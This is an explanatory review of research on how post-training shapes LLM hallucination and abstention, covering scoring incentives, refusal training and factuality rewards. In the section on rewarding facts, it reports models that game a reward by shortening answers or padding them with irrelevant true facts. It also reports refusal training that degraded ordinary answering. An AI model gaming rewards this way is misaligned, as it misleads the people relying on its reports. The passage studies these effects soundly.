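Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give more direct evidence that training can discourage abstention. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. The models reasoned before answering, but the reward depended only on the final answer. If a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrected itself and then answered correctly, training reinforced the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

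Atmakuru and Goyal turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions. After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods about 4.8 percentage points more often. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. Retracting a false statement barely affected how well the models retained it. The models also became 7.2% less likely on average to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had been rewarded for.

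The effect could be widespread, since 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. But a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would write the falsehood on its own, and the experiment had no comparison condition that rewarded abstaining.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Models may also guess because users prefer a model that answers, as Goldberg's speculation about product managers suggests. GPT-5-thinking-mini left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and some people would find that annoying even if they wanted fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidelines rank admitting uncertainty above giving information that may be wrong, but they didn't measure what users prefer.

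There is some evidence that training on an automatic judge's preferences would tend to reward less accurate models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose the more helpful of two long answers. It preferred QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although only 38% of QwQ's claims were supported, compared with 51% of Qwen's. QwQ did give more supported claims in total. DeepSeek R1 gave fewer than DeepSeek V3, and a smaller share of its claims were supported, yet it still won 55% of the time. However, GPT-4o's choices may not match those of users, and the winning answers may have been better in other ways.

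Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing will still matter as models learn more and search the web, because searches sometimes fail, and when they do, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Some facts are also unavailable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A small model may even be better able to recognize its limits. If it has learned no Māori, it can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether its answer would be right.

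Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalize wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little influence beside hundreds that count only accuracy. They want the main tests to change their scoring. Choosing the penalty is difficult because, as the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues points out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question.

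Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also fits short questions better than long texts, because it sorts replies only into right, wrong and "I don't know".

### Training a model to refuse

*Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024), an early attempt to train a model against fabrication, shows how such training can damage its other abilities. The paper used Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model, which was given questions with passages that contained either the answer or only closely related information. For a question about the theory of the photoelectric effect, developed in 1905, the passage might describe the effect's discovery in 1887.

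They first trained the model to label each passage "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". It became much better at refusing unanswerable questions but much worse at answering the others. Ordinary question-answering practice restored its answers and ruined its refusals. They then tried adding an extra demand to each practice question, such as a word limit or a particular tense, and training the model to check that it had followed every instruction:

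| Training | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Labeling passages | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Labeling, then ordinary practice | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Labeling, then practice with extra instructions | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The last version refused more often than the original model without giving fewer correct answers, so it must have become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The improvement depended partly on the format. When Li and colleagues had it answer first and add a label afterwards, it recognized only 66% of the unanswerable questions, down from 84% after the labeling stage.

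Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, tried to teach a more general habit with questions about things that don't exist. Each question in their training set, HypoTermInstruct, either concerned real terms or paired a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". For the paired questions, the target answer explained the real term and stated that the other was unknown. The researchers used three search engines and a large collection of training text to check that the invented terms didn't exist.

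They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in base and chat versions, under 100 different settings. For each setting, they trained one copy on general instruction data and another on the same amount of data with about 13% replaced by HypoTermInstruct. That made 800 runs, or 400 matched pairs. These are the median differences between the pairs:

| Model | Invented-term test | FActScore | General knowledge | Safety |
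|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.19% | +0.39% | −0.26% | −1.87% |
| Llama, chat | +1.15% | +0.86% | −0.26% | −0.58% |
| Gemma, base | +24.95% | +0.69% | −0.35% | −2.29% |
| Gemma, chat | +25.91% | +0.61% | −0.31% | −0.46% |

Gemma improved greatly on the kind of question it had practiced, while Llama hardly changed. FActScore, which checks the claims in biographies, improved by less than 1% in every case, so most of what Gemma learned didn't carry over to ordinary writing. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel compare biographies of the singer Liam Payne written by two copies of a model. Both copies wrongly called him an actor, but only the one without the special training invented an acting career for him. The researchers chose this example from the pair with the largest difference in scores, so it illustrates a possible effect of the training more than a typical one.

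On questions about real terms, the share of substantive answers rose in all four cases, so the small gains didn't come from saying much less. Explicit refusals rose by up to 1.84%, but the models also ignored the terms less often. Gemma's answers about invented terms became more than 40% longer, apparently because it explained the real term in more detail.

Safety scores on a test of harmful requests also fell in all four cases, though only the falls in the base models were statistically significant. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the models learned to be helpful whenever their confidence in a subject was high, even if the subject was dangerous. Later safety training might repair this, but they didn't test that.

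### Rewarding facts without rewarding silence

Reinforcement learning can directly change the reward for guessing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, so this scheme discourages only guesses that are less likely than that to be right. To make a model abstain below 75% confidence, a refusal would have to score 0.75 points.

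Long answers need a different reward, since one that rewards only precision can favor saying very little. Chen and colleagues report that their model learned to write much shorter answers when they rewarded factuality alone. When they also rewarded detail, the model could pad its answers with irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

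Their reward therefore has three parts. If F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T the total number of claims, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

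| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

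In this comparison, rewarding factuality alone raised the number of true claims from 23.5 to 30.0, which doesn't fit the report of much shorter answers. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain the increase, because it makes the factuality reward favor detail too. An answer with two supported claims and no errors scores only 2/3, or 0.67, while one with 17 supported claims and three errors scores 17/21, or 0.81.

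Answers did get shorter in an earlier stage. Fine-tuning the model on the most precise of ten answers raised precision by 11 points but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

Relevance mattered more than an explicit reward for detail. Chen and colleagues' main model was trained without that reward, yet it made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. A higher threshold for including claims can't explain both changes. The model may have learned to recall more, to choose safer facts, or both. Almost a third of its claims still lacked support, and no person checked the results.

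*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a different reward, which depends only on whether a checker finds any contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents. Like the all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding, this could encourage short answers, although the training also penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behavior. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* checks answers against a list of facts and penalizes excessive length, so it discourages both omission and padding.

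### Whether a trained model still needs the instruction

Training can make an instruction more effective. In their main test, Li and colleagues instructed every model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage lacked the answer. The original Llama 2 did so for 58% of the unanswerable questions, and the fully trained version did so for 93%. They didn't run that test without the instruction, so it is unclear how much the trained model still needed it.

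HypoTermInstruct is better evidence that training can replace an instruction, because it trained Gemma to admit that it didn't know invented terms, even with no instruction to do so in the prompt. But Gemma's biographies barely changed, which suggests that a developer who wants fewer fabrications on other tasks would still have reason to try an instruction.

A model that abstains by default may also need an instruction to guess. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once each question included its scoring rule. GPT-5-mini had apparently been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly, a side effect of the kind Goldberg asked about.

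The result doesn't show that GPT-5-mini can follow every threshold it is given. Wang and colleagues found that it answered nearly every question even when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for errors. Leading models also still differ widely in how they respond to AA-Omniscience's request to admit ignorance.

Even a perfectly trained model couldn't choose the right threshold without knowing how its answer will be used. Developers can train in a sensible default, but whoever writes the prompt still has to tell the model when a task calls for a different one.
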